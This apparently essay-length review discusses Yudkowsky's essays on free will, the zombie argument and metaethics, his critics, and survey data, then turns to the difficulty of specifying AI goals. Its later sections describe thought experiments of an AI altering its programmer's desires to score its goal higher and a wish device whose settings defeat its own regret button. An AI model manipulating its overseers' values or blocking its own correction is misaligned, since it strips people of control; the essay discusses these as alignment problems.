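When Muehlhauser argued in 2011 that LessWrong had a lot in common with academic philosophy, Yudkowsky offered free will as a test of how they differed. He had written about free will between March and June 2008, around the same time as the quantum mechanics essays and a long attack on a well-known argument about consciousness. He thought philosophers should have been working out why human minds find such subjects puzzling instead of continuing to debate them.

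### Dissolving a question

Yudkowsky's first example is the old riddle about whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two people can still argue about the answer after agreeing that the tree shakes the air and that nobody has the experience of hearing it, even though they then have no fact left to disagree about.

He drew a small neural network to explain why the argument still feels as if it is about something. In this model, the brain represents "sound" with a central unit connected to outer units for features such as "shakes the air" and "someone hears it". These features usually occur together, so the central unit settles on yes or no. When one occurs without the other, a person can know the state of every outer unit while the central unit is still undecided. The person experiences this as an unanswered question about the tree.

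In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Yudkowsky turned this into a general method. He wrote that many philosophers share a "dangerous instinct" to answer any question they hear. When asked whether people have free will, they weigh the arguments on each side and publish the result. He wanted them to identify the mental process that makes people argue about free will. After a complete explanation, nobody should feel that a question remains.

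That feeling is a poor test of success. Yudkowsky warned readers that they could think they had finished when they hadn't, and one reader pointed out that someone who has finished can't be sure of it either. People can also stop feeling puzzled because they are tired of the problem.

Explaining why people hold a belief also doesn't show whether it is true. People believe in trees because they see them, so trees are part of the explanation. But hallucinations might explain why some people believe in ghosts, even if there are no ghosts. So the method must also check whether the thing people believe in helps cause their belief. Yudkowsky's argument about consciousness depends on that step.

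### Free will

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A person who chose tea this morning was always going to choose tea, so it seems wrong to say that they could have chosen coffee. Yudkowsky set this problem as homework for his readers and gave his own answer three months later.

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), he asks them to think about a simple AI program that makes plans. The program starts with a list of actions labelled "reachable", and gives the same label to whatever those actions would bring about. If it can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break a window, then it can break the window. It predicts the result of each action and picks the best:

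chosen action = the a in A with the highest V(f(s, a)).

Here A is the list of actions, s is the present situation, f(s, a) is the predicted result of taking action a, and V is the value of that result. A chess program works this way. Suppose it has three legal moves and scores them +0.2, −1.5 and +0.9. It plays the third, and would do so every time it reached that position. But it has to treat all three as available to find the third move, because the scores don't exist until it calculates them.

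Yudkowsky thinks that a mind labels as "reachable" the actions it still has to compare, and that people experience this label as the feeling that they could do something. He sees no conflict between this feeling and determinism, because a deterministic mind also has to compare actions. In his view, people see a contradiction because they take determinism to mean that every action except one should be labeled "ruled out", which doesn't match how it feels to decide.

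In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky adds that people feel free partly because they don't yet know what they will decide. In his example, someone rescues toddlers from a burning building, and a critic says that the true source of the decision was the superhero comics the rescuer read as a child. Yudkowsky answers that even someone who pictures Batman running into the building might not know what they will do, and could still go in or stay out, depending on what they wanted. Events have long causal histories, so the comics can be a cause without the decision being any less of one. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), he writes, "Physics underlies our decisions and includes our decisions." He called his position "Requiredism" because he held that a person can control the future only if actions have regular effects.

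#### Similar explanations by other researchers

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had already published almost the same explanation. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) wrote that people have the sensation of free will because they generate their options with a non-deterministic theory, although the mechanism that does this is deterministic, and because they can observe the stage at which they have identified those options. McCarthy (2000) had argued that useful robots would need a similar kind of free will and that some agents have more of it than others. His aims were mainly technological, and he said he would not try to console people who found determinism distressing.

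Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, also includes a search through imagined alternatives, but as only one of four capacities involved in free will. The others are access to unpredictability, the ability to adjust it to suit one's goals, and a conscious self that a person builds up and uses in choosing. He thinks a free agent has to escape its own history in a way that the agent itself guides. His agreement about search makes that part of Yudkowsky's account more plausible, but his three additional capacities show that researchers disagree about whether search is enough.

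#### What philosophers find missing

Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. A commenter who had taken a university course on free will told Yudkowsky that his position was almost exactly "classical compatibilism", the view of Thomas Hobbes and David Hume that people are free when they can do what they want without anything stopping them. Yudkowsky adds an account of why people doubt this.

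The label alone can't make someone free. In an example from John Locke, a man wakes up in a locked room with a friend he is glad to see, and chooses to stay. He thinks he could leave, but he is wrong. Yudkowsky can answer that the man is free to leave only if trying would get him out, and his phrase "if you wanted to" suggests such a condition. But classical compatibilists define freedom the same way, and their definition has a well-known problem. A woman with a severe phobia might pick up a spider if she wanted to, while being unable to want to. Most people would hesitate to say she is free to pick it up.

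Philosophers who think determinism rules out free will also have an argument that the label does not address. According to Peter van Inwagen's "consequence argument", if determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and events before they were born. Nobody controls either, so nobody controls what follows from them. Yudkowsky would reply that a decision is one of the steps by which the past produces the future, so a person does control the result. His opponents accept that decisions have effects, but deny that this is enough for control when something outside the person settled the decision in advance.

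They care about this partly because of desert, the idea that a wrongdoer deserves blame or punishment even if it does no good. The chess program searches, labels its moves and picks one, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for losing, so something more must make people responsible. Many compatibilists say it is the ability to understand and respond to reasons, which a chess program lacks.

Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that anyone has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame, asks readers to imagine scientists who shape all of a man's desires so that he will commit a murder. The man still considers his options and acts on his own reasons. If he doesn't deserve punishment, Pereboom argues, it is hard to see why he would if his genes and upbringing had shaped him just as completely. One possible reply is to give up the idea that criminals deserve punishment and punish them only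 as a deterrent. Yudkowsky discussed responsibility in a separate essay, but his explanation of "could" doesn't settle what criminals deserve, because it explains only why a choice feels open to the person making it, which people on every side of that dispute can accept.

### The zombie argument

A month after "Dissolving the Question", Yudkowsky turned to philosophical zombies. A zombie in this sense is physically identical to a person and behaves in exactly the same way, but has no conscious experience. The philosopher David Chalmers used zombies in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

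1. People can conceive, without any contradiction, of a world that matches ours atom for atom but contains no consciousness.
2. Anything they can conceive of in this way is possible.
3. If such a world is possible, the physical facts do not guarantee that anyone is conscious.
4. Physicalism requires that they do, so physicalism is false.

Let P stand for all the physical facts and Q for the fact that someone is conscious. Physicalism implies □(P → Q), meaning that Q is true in every possible world where P is true. A single possible zombie world, where P is true and Q is false, would make the formula false.

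The argument depends on a difference between consciousness and other things made of atoms. Richard Chappell, a philosophy student who blogged about the subject, illustrated the difference with aeroplanes. Nobody can coherently imagine a world physically identical to ours but without flying aeroplanes, because atoms arranged like a Boeing at 10,000 feet are an aeroplane. He thought that people could imagine the atoms of a brain without experience and not contradict themselves in the same way.

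Many physicalists accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Before chemists discovered what water is, people could imagine water without hydrogen and notice no contradiction, but water is H₂O, so no such water is possible. Consciousness might likewise be a brain process, even if people can imagine that process without consciousness. Yudkowsky instead attacked premise 1.

#### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Yudkowsky first argues that failing to notice a contradiction doesn't mean there isn't one. Checking whether even simple logical statements can all be true together can be extremely hard. Someone who tests 3, 5 and 7 might conclude that all odd numbers are prime, though the next odd number, 9, is not.

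He then looks for the contradiction. He suggests that zombies seem easy to imagine because people think of consciousness as a passive listener that hears their thoughts without affecting them. But people also notice that they are aware and say so aloud, and if the listener causes them to say it, it isn't passive.

Chalmers's zombie twin would make the same complaints about the mystery of consciousness and write the same books, and every keystroke would have the same physical causes in both worlds. Chalmers had pointed this out himself and called it "at once delightful and disturbing". He wrote that the explanation of his own claims about consciousness therefore does not depend on consciousness. Yudkowsky called this "the largest bullet ever bitten in the history of time".

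Yudkowsky's main objection is that a zombie would talk about consciousness for reasons that have nothing to do with consciousness. If the same reasons explain what Chalmers writes, his books are correct only by coincidence. Chalmers had answered that having an experience justifies believing in it, and that a zombie has no experiences. Yudkowsky replied that Chalmers's physical brain wrote that answer too, and that a zombie's brain would write the same one.

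Yudkowsky compares three theories. In the first, consciousness is a non-physical substance that affects the brain, as Descartes thought. In the second, it is a physical process that nobody yet understands. In the third, epiphenomenalism, it is a non-physical property that has no physical effects. Epiphenomenalism needs a further explanation for why people talk about consciousness, and it requires that what they say happens to match what they experience. Since each added claim lowers a theory's probability, Yudkowsky considers epiphenomenalism worse than either of the others.

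Yudkowsky also thought about the problem as someone who wanted to design an AI. If a program that could modify itself found that one of its parts recorded "B" whether or not B was true, it should treat that part as faulty. He thought any theory of knowledge had to pass the same test, and that epiphenomenalists fail it when they explain their own belief in consciousness.

This is a strong argument against epiphenomenalism. But Yudkowsky does not explain consciousness or identify the brain process that makes people find it mysterious. He expects that someone who knew exactly why people talk about consciousness would see where the intuition goes wrong. He had tried to supply such an explanation for free will, but for consciousness he only predicts that there will be one.

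The method may also be harder to apply to consciousness. Someone can explain why the future feels open even if it isn't. But if someone claims that people only seem to have experiences, a critic can reply that seeming is itself an experience. Illusionist philosophers answer that "seeming" just means being disposed to judge that something is so, and that a physical system can have such a disposition.

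#### Chalmers's reply

In a comment on the essay, Chalmers wrote that he endorsed the claim that zombies are logically possible, but did not endorse the claim that consciousness has no effects. He thought Yudkowsky had argued only against the second claim, which was a much easier target.

Chalmers thinks the zombie argument leaves three options: epiphenomenalism, interactionism and Russellian monism. Interactionism holds that non-physical consciousness affects the brain. Russellian monism holds that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself, and that this inner nature either is conscious or gives rise to consciousness. Refuting epiphenomenalism therefore leaves two options, neither of which is physicalism in the usual sense.

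Interactionists think consciousness affects the brain, but they can still believe zombies are possible. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, illustrates this with Casper, an invisible ghost who occasionally makes a planet vanish by wishing it away. In another possible world there is no Casper, but a different law makes the same planets vanish at the same moments. The two worlds are physically identical, even though Casper does something in one of them. In the same way, an interactionist can imagine a world where brain cells fire just as they do here, but without consciousness causing any of it.

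Yudkowsky replied to Chalmers that the two claims imply each other. If consciousness helps to cause speech, a world without it lacks some of the causes of speech, and its zombies write papers on consciousness "for literally no reason". He considered such a world an incomplete description rather than a real possibility. He admitted that he found Russellian monism harder to assess and was still confused about some of the issues.

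The disagreement depends on what the zombie world has to share with ours. If it has to share only the physical events, Chalmers is right, because events with no cause, or a different cause, may be strange but are not contradictory. If it must also contain the complete causes of those events, and all of them are physical, then consciousness can't be an additional cause in our world either. That would rule out interactionism. Philosophers call the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause the "causal closure" of physics. Many accept it, so Yudkowsky's argument does challenge people who think zombies are possible. But he needed to state causal closure as a premise, and even then Chalmers could have turned to Russellian monism, which Yudkowsky had not refuted.

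#### Chappell's defence

Chappell did accept epiphenomenalism, so Yudkowsky's argument applied directly to him. Chappell was a student in 2008 and later became a professor of philosophy. He had accused Yudkowsky of not engaging with the complex arguments of real philosophers, and Yudkowsky presented the 6,600-word essay as his answer. Chappell called it "certainly an improvement" and made four objections.

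The first was that Yudkowsky had shown only that the zombie world is strange, without finding a contradiction in it. This is correct, although Yudkowsky could reply that the burden of proof is on those who say such a world is possible. The next day he argued that philosophers should have clearly different words for not having noticed a contradiction and for having shown that there is none.

Chappell also argued that the match between speech and experience was not a miracle, because a law of nature guarantees it, just as other laws fix the strength of gravity. A commenter compared this with the question of why the laws of physics allow life. If there are many universes with different laws, observers will find themselves only in those that allow life. But creatures whose experiences didn't match their words would still be conscious, so the same reasoning can't explain why ours match.

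His third objection was that zombies don't reach mistaken conclusions, because their words mean nothing. He compared the zombie's book to one that monkeys had typed by chance, which has only the meaning a reader gives it. Another commenter answered that someone would have to search through a vast amount of gibberish to find the monkeys' book, and would supply its meaning by choosing it. A zombie produces its book without anyone selecting it, and the book's arguments might persuade a conscious reader. It is also unclear whether a zombie who says that the sun will rise tomorrow means nothing by it.

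Finally, Chappell said that Yudkowsky was assuming that people can know about something only if it helps to cause their belief. This requirement is part of Yudkowsky's idea of evidence, and it is their central disagreement. Chappell, like Chalmers, thinks that experience directly justifies beliefs about itself. The causal requirement is reasonable for trees and planets, but a philosopher who thinks consciousness is a special case will not accept it without an argument.

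### The 2023 dispute

Bentham's Bulldog, an undergraduate, had admired Yudkowsky at school but had come to think him often wrong and far too sure of himself. In the 2023 post, his first example was the zombie essay, followed by Yudkowsky's work on decision theory and his views on animals. He accused Yudkowsky of misstating the zombie argument. In the essay, Yudkowsky tells readers he is not attacking a straw man and refers them to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to its entry on zombies, people who believe zombies are possible may be interactionists.

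When the post appeared on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky quoted a different passage from the same entry, which says that zombies must be subject to causal closure. He said he had meant that philosophers are confused about what the thought experiment shows, not that they openly treat zombies as proof of epiphenomenalism. This is a better argument than the original, but the essay does say, falsely, that "epiphenomenalism" is the standard term for what believers in zombies conclude. Chalmers had explained the distinction to Yudkowsky fifteen years earlier.

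Bentham's Bulldog overstated his criticism when he wrote that no publishing academic philosopher could make such an error. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was wrong, but called the mistake subtle and said many philosophers think the possibility of zombies leads to epiphenomenalism when combined with other plausible assumptions. Another commenter said that illusionists often argue the same way. Bentham's Bulldog then conceded that he had exaggerated. He had also offered to bet that Chalmers, Chappell or the philosopher Philip Goff would side with him, until someone noted that none of the three is a physicalist.

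The argument about animals concerned Yudkowsky's claim on Facebook that pigs almost certainly have no experiences. He believed that experience requires a mind that can reflect on itself in ways a pig's can't. Bentham's Bulldog replied that other mammals share the brain structures involved in human emotions, behave like people in pain, and become addicted to many of the same drugs. He thought it better to start from this evidence than from a general theory of consciousness. The commenter with the doctorate called Yudkowsky's view an extreme minority position, but pointed out that the philosopher Peter Carruthers had once defended something similar.

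### What philosophers believe

The PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers runs with David Bourget, shows which of these conclusions are unusual among philosophers. In 2020 they invited about 7,700 philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 took part. The table combines respondents who accepted an answer with those who leaned toward it. The percentages do not add up to 100 because some people were undecided or gave other answers.

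| Subject | Answer closest to Yudkowsky's | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatible with determinism, 59% | Exists but is incompatible with determinism, 19%; does not exist, 11% |
| The mind | Physicalism, 52% | Non-physicalism, 32% |
| Zombies | Inconceivable, 16% | Conceivable but impossible, 37%; possible, 24% |

Yudkowsky's conclusion about free will is the usual one among philosophers, and a narrow majority of them accept physicalism. A newcomer who learned these positions from the Sequences and saw them as a rebellion against philosophy was mistaken. Yudkowsky also guessed that most philosophers of consciousness might think zombies are possible. Only about a quarter of philosophers in general do, although specialists may differ.

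But his claim that zombies are incoherent is the least popular of the three answers. If the same people answered both questions, at most about a third of the physicalists could agree with him (16 ÷ 52 ≈ 31%). The rest share his conclusion about the mind but not his objection to zombies. His view of pigs is even less common. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about pigs, but 89% of respondents thought cats are conscious.

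A majority can hold a view for many reasons, so these figures don't measure how good Yudkowsky's arguments are. Physicalism may well be true even though he did not refute Chalmers. The 59% for compatibilism is also no evidence that the brain labels actions in the way he describes, which is a question for psychologists and neuroscientists. Someone who thinks free will is an illusion could accept his whole account of the label as an explanation of the illusion.

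## The essays on ethics

Yudkowsky treated ethics much as he had treated free will, by asking what the brain does when it labels something "right". The posts collected in LessWrong's *Metaethics* date from June to August 2008. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, metaethics covers questions such as whether there are moral facts, how they relate to other facts, and how people learn about them. It does not try to settle which acts are right.

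Yudkowsky had a practical reason to care about ethics, since he wanted to build an AI that would do what is right. In 1996 he had hoped that a machine free of human flaws would arrive at virtue by itself, and in the essays he explains why he gave up that hope.

### No argument persuades every mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them. A claim about every one of these minds has that many chances to be false, so he thinks that for any argument, at least one possible mind would reject it.

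Counting possible minds doesn't prove that no argument would persuade them all, since a claim can hold for any number of cases (every whole number has a successor). Yudkowsky's physical argument is better. When a mind accepts an argument, something in it changes, such as a transistor that starts to output +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a device that sets the output to −3 volts at that moment. The device would work however good the argument was. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments", but of the minds that process them.

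The same is true of arguments about facts. Suppose that someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A common rule, due to Laplace, gives the probability that the next ball is red as

(4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7.

Yudkowsky points out that a mind with a different prior could also follow Bayes' theorem and arrive at 2/7. For example, it might be certain that the barrel started with six balls of each colour and that nobody puts drawn balls back, so two of the seven remaining balls would be red.

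If a machine rejected arithmetic, 2 + 3 would still equal 5. Likewise, the fact that some minds would reject a moral argument doesn't show that the argument is bad, or that morality is only opinion. Yudkowsky says that an argument's validity, wherever it comes from, can't come from the power to persuade everyone. Someone who believes in objective moral facts could accept the whole essay, unless they also believed that every possible mind would recognise those facts.

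### Where justification starts

Yudkowsky sets out his own theory in *The Meaning of Right*. A train is approaching a child on the tracks, and pressing a button will pull a string that flips a switch that stops the train. Someone who asks why they should press the button can follow this chain to saving the child's life. If they then ask why the child should live, they could answer that the child might become a great scientist, but that raises the question of why scientists matter. The answers eventually have to end in something the person already values.

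Yudkowsky had once thought he could doubt all his values at once. He later wished he could ask his younger self why, if he knew nothing about morality, he didn't accept "do whatever Emperor Ming says" as the whole of it. To reject that rule, a person must have some idea of what morality is. Removing every assumption from a mind would not make it an impartial judge, because it would be no more able to judge than a rock.

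People can still criticise the values they start with. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and calls this his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that there is no general rule to obey intuitions. The man can weigh his disgust against other facts he cares about, such as that the marriage harms nobody and that both partners want it. People usually argue about ethics this way, but weighing values against each other can't reveal a mistake that all of a person's values share.

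### A fixed standard

Yudkowsky then describes a simple machine for saving children. It works backward from situations in which the child lives and labels whatever leads to them. It also labels the situations it can reach, like the planning program in his account of free will. When the two sets of labels meet, it has a plan. For this machine, "should" would mean "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky thinks the human "should" works similarly but stands for a much longer list, including survival, happiness, fairness and control over one's own life. The list also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind. People can't write the list down because they use it without being able to inspect it.

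He next has to say whose standard the word "right" refers to. He had discussed a similar choice using the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and forgot to ask what a giant insect finds attractive. A word like "attractive" can work in two ways:

- Attractive(observer, person) depends on who is looking.
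- Attractive(person) applies one particular observer's taste.

Yudkowsky uses "right" in the second way, to mean one particular standard. If a pill made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong. If everyone on Earth took the pill and approved of murder, murder would still be wrong, because "wrong" here refers to the standard of people who haven't taken it.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* explains why an AI told to do what its programmer wants could have a reason to change what the programmer wants. Suppose the AI scores a situation by multiplying the strength of the programmer's desire by the amount of the thing desired. If the programmer wants something scarce with a strength of 1, 20 units of it score 20. If the AI alters the programmer to want iron atoms with a strength of 2, 30 units of iron score 60. People don't judge the future this way, or they would welcome a drug that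 made them love whatever is easiest to get.

Yudkowsky compares two calculators. One works out 2 + 3, while the other works out what it will display when someone enters 2 + 3, so whatever it displays is correct. In his view, people who ask what is right resemble the first, because they can get the answer wrong.

#### The alien's point of view

Yudkowsky's "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps", another story from that August, is about aliens who care about gathering pebbles into correct heaps. To a human observer, the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. Suppose one of these aliens sees a man pull a child off the tracks. It could study humans until it predicted their moral judgments perfectly, and it could agree that the rescue was right. It would still have no reason to rescue a child itself, since it cares about heaps.

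Likewise, the man can work out that 13 pebbles make a correct heap and 15 do not, but he doesn't feel obliged to take two away. The man and the alien can agree on every fact, including the moral ones, and still act differently. A moral claim can therefore be true without giving every mind that understands it a reason to act.

### Among the standard positions

The table compares Yudkowsky's view with five better-known ones. All of them come in several versions.

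| Position | What "murder is wrong" amounts to | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism, in a strong form | A fact that holds whatever anyone thinks or wants, and that any rational being could recognise as a reason | Agrees that opinion can't change it; denies that it gives every mind a reason |
| Relativism | True by the standard of some person or society | Keeps one standard fixed, even when discussing people who have another |
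| Expressivism | An expression of disapproval, not a description | Thinks that it describes something and can be true or false |
| Ideal-observer theory | A fully informed, impartial judge would disapprove of murder | Starts from actual human values, which the judge might not share |
| Frank Jackson's moral functionalism | Murder has the property that fills the role of "wrong" in people's moral beliefs, after they have thought them through | Very similar, but describes the role as a computation |

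Readers have disagreed about whether Yudkowsky is a moral realist or a relativist because they use different tests. He is a realist if that means anyone who thinks some moral claims are true regardless of people's opinions. But as the commenter Allan Crossman told him, no one can show that one moral standard is more correct than another without relying on one of them. Crossman thought this made Yudkowsky close to a relativist. Yudkowsky called his view "real and objective, just not universal", which fits both descriptions.

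Yudkowsky's wording also confused people. He sometimes wrote "h-right" for what is right by the human standard, and one reader gave up soon after Yudkowsky seemed to declare that h-right simply is right. Two later LessWrong discussions were titled "What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?" and "Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?"

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's view as "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it makes what is right depend on what the person would decide, as in the second calculator. Ord then asked about Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's after hearing certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that "should" ordinarily takes account of how a person would respond to arguments, so what Mary should do may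 well be to increase everyone's pleasure. Ord's summary gives the same answer, and the two views differ only when something other than argument, such as a drug, changes what Mary would want.

Yudkowsky then has to say which influences count as arguments, which he admits is itself a moral judgment. He also admits that people who heard the same arguments in a different order might end up with different values. If so, a person's present values may not determine a single standard, and it is too strong to call the standard "fixed".

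### What critics asked

Robin Hanson, the first to comment on *The Meaning of Right*, asked Yudkowsky for a short summary and then asked what it means for an argument to "sway" someone. If it means getting them to act, morality is what people would want after thinking everything through. If it means only getting them to agree that an act is moral, Yudkowsky still had to say what they are agreeing to. Yudkowsky replied that there should be a separate word for the part of people's values that concerns others and that they expect to share. This part doesn't always determine what people do, so they can know what is right and not do it.

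A later critic turned Hanson's question into one about accuracy, asking what the brain's answer has to match to be correct if the brain computes what is moral. Yudkowsky's reply is to imagine creatures whose brains automatically see the remainder when a number of objects is divided by 5. A group of 17 looks "two-ish" to them, and a creature that saw it as "three-ish" would be mistaken, even though the objects have no physical tag marked "2". A brain can likewise make mistakes in applying its own moral standard.

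The critic also asked why anyone should follow that standard, since he might decide that his inherited moral reactions were harmful and override them. Someone asked whether he planned to do this with his spleen. He answered that he would use another part of his brain, which is a fair reply because people have motives besides their moral reactions. Yudkowsky's only answer to "why be moral?" is to point to the child on the tracks, which may satisfy people who care about the child but gives others no reason to be moral.

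#### Chappell on disagreement

Richard Chappell, who had also argued with Yudkowsky about zombies, thought the theory depended on "right" being a "rigid designator", a term that refers to the same thing even when people talk about imaginary situations. "Eight" is a rigid designator because it would still refer to eight if the Sun had ten planets, whereas "the number of planets" would then refer to ten. On his reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z" because those are the things the speaker desires. If the speaker had a killer's desires, murder would still be wrong, but the speaker would use the word "right" for something else.

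Chappell's main objection was that this makes some disagreements impossible. Suppose Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally thinks it is permissible, and that no information or argument would change either's mind. If "wrong" refers to each speaker's own standard, they are not contradicting each other, though most people would say they are.

Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of this objection in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He pointed out that Bob doesn't have direct access to what his own standard implies and may be mistaken about it. Bob and Sally can therefore have a real argument if they share a standard and at least one of them has misapplied it. Yudkowsky expected most people to have similar standards because human brains are so alike.

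That covers many actual disputes, but Chappell was asking about people who have made no such mistakes. A reader of *The Meaning of Right* described a similar pair, one of whom ultimately cares about satisfying preferences and the other about following rules that everyone could accept. Yudkowsky would have to say that each of them is correct by a different standard. It is an open question how many people are like this. The similarity of human brains is weak evidence about it, since people with very similar brains have defended both slavery and its abolition.

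Chappell also thought that people could coherently ask whether their deepest values are mistaken, even after they have considered every argument. The philosopher G. E. Moore had made the related point that, for any natural property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", it seems reasonable to ask whether things with that property are good. Yudkowsky replied that the question seems open because nobody can see their own standard written out, and that if they could, asking why it is right would be like asking why 4 = 4.

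This explains why the question might feel open when it isn't. But one LessWrong user, who was uncertain whether objective morality exists, said he could and did doubt whether even humanity's fully considered values were on the right track. Chappell advised people who don't believe in an independent standard to become error theorists, who hold that moral claims try to describe such a standard and are false because none exists. Error theorists and Yudkowsky agree that there is no such standard, but disagree about whether moral words that seem to refer to one are still worth using.

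#### Pigliucci on logic and biology

*LessWrong on morality and logic* (Pigliucci, 2013) discusses a later essay by Yudkowsky. Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, regarded the Singularity (the transformation that an intelligence explosion is supposed to bring) and related ideas as borderline pseudoscience. He had a hard time taking several other LessWrong positions too seriously, but he thought Yudkowsky was largely right in this essay. In it, three people find a pie at the same moment. One wants all of it, one wants equal shares, and one wants to take everybody's idea of fairness into account. Yudkowsky thinks fairness means a third each, whatever the person who wants the whole pie says, and Pigliucci agreed.

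Pigliucci objected to Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgment is "logic all the way down". He argued that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics shows that life is better than paperclips. He thought the axioms come from the biology of conscious social animals. The first person to reply suspected that the two men agreed more than Pigliucci realised, because Yudkowsky would also say that biology explains why humans care about morality rather than paperclips.

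*The Meaning of Right* supports that reply, since Yudkowsky writes that natural selection gave people their values. But the two may still differ about what would happen if human nature changed. If moral axioms come from whatever nature humans have, a species that evolved to enjoy murder might have no reason to condemn it. Yudkowsky would say that murder was still wrong and that the species didn't care. He needs biology to explain how people got their standard, but not to state what it requires.

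#### A moral realist's complaint

In December 2022 a moral realist posted a long criticism of LessWrong users for rejecting objective morality so confidently when most philosophers accept it. One example was a dinosaur tearing out another's throat, which seems bad even though nobody had moral beliefs yet. Another was torturing infants for fun, which would be wrong even if everyone approved.

These examples count against a relativist who thinks that a society's approval makes an act right, but not against Yudkowsky. By his fixed standard, the dinosaur's agony was bad and the torture would be wrong, whatever anyone thinks. One person who replied noted that Yudkowsky's position is technically a realist one. The examples would count against Yudkowsky only if the author could show that a mind without human values also has a reason to object to the torture.

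Another reply used an argument like the one Yudkowsky had made about zombies. The author had called moral facts "causally inert", meaning that they have no effects. If so, they can't cause anyone to believe in them. A realist could answer that numbers have no effects either, but people still know about them. The realist would then have to explain how people come to know moral facts, when they agree about ethics much less than about arithmetic.

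### Intelligence without good values

A newcomer who accepted these essays would not expect an AI to become good just by becoming intelligent. Greater intelligence would help the pebble-sorting aliens build correct heaps, and might help them understand human ethics, but it would not make them care about children. Nick Bostrom later named this idea the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the worry that the result could be disastrous if an intelligence explosion produced an AI that nobody could stop and whose goals differed from ours.

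The thesis needs only Yudkowsky's earlier point that someone could build a mind unmoved by a good argument, not his account of the word "right". Chappell rejected Yudkowsky's metaethics but thought it obviously false that all intelligent agents would come to share human values. He would call an alien that wants to eat babies unreasonable, but that judgment would not stop the alien from eating them. The 2022 critic also agreed with LessWrong users about the risks of AI. One person replied that moral realism was beside the point because engineers could clearly build a machine that pursues a goal without caring whether the goal is good.

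A moral realist has a reason to reject the thesis only if they also think that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the moral facts and that knowing them would make it act on them. Many realists don't believe the second claim, because people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

Yudkowsky's argument about possible minds is much weaker as a forecast, because it shows that an intelligent machine could have bad values, not that the machines people build will have them. As a commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* pointed out, engineers might write an AI's program themselves, evolve it in simulations, or copy the workings of a human brain, and a copied brain might come with a person's values. Estimating how likely bad values are therefore requires studying how engineers make these systems.

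Metaethics matters more for deciding what values to give an AI. Someone who shares Chappell's view might want it to look for moral truths that humanity has missed. One person arguing with him said he would be content with a powerful AI that correctly followed his own values, whether or not they were right by any other standard. If Bob and Sally would still disagree after hearing every argument, the AI's designers would also have to decide whose values it should follow, and they could not use Yudkowsky's theory to choose.

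## The essays on wishes and evolution in the debate about AI goals

Even if designers agreed on whose values an AI should follow, they would still have to build those values into it. Yudkowsky wrote about that problem in November 2007, before the essays on ethics. Within about three weeks, he posted several essays on evolution and a story about a wish-granting device. People who disagree about the danger from AI still argue over both.

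### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother inside. They own an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a suitable outcome occurs. The user sets the probability r of a reset for each outcome, and the odds between any two outcomes, A and B, become

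P(A) × (1 − r_A) : P(B) × (1 − r_B).

If a fair coin has a 99% chance of causing a reset when it lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

The Pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user holds up a photo of their mother and sets the Pump to make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The Pump also has a button for users who regret a wish, but its settings make any future in which someone presses it extremely unlikely, and a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it.

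If the user rules out explosions, the user's mother might still fall from a window and break her neck. They also care whether she suffers burns or terror, and whether the family dog dies in the rescue. People reject blowing up the building because they foresee that their mother would die, not because they have stored a rule against it. A safe wish would therefore have to include the user's judgment of every possible course of events. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description of human values exists, but he thinks it is long, and concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie is safe only if it judges outcomes as the user would, and then the user doesn't need to make a wish.

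An incomplete wish can be fairly safe with a weak Pump but fatal with a powerful one, because the powerful one favours extreme outcomes more strongly. Suppose that a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the mother out, and that an explosion has a 1 in a million chance of throwing her much farther. If the chance of a reset is 99% after the rescue and zero after the explosion, the rescue is still 1,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the chance of a reset after the rescue is 99.999999%, the explosion becomes 1,000 times as likely as the rescue.

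Newcomers learned the story as a lesson about AI. *Value is complex and fragile*, an online introduction to the subject, retells it and says an Outcome Pump is a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a "super-butler". A mind that didn't evolve with humans would lack their common sense, so someone who wanted a cake would have to tell it not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas.

### Barnett's challenge

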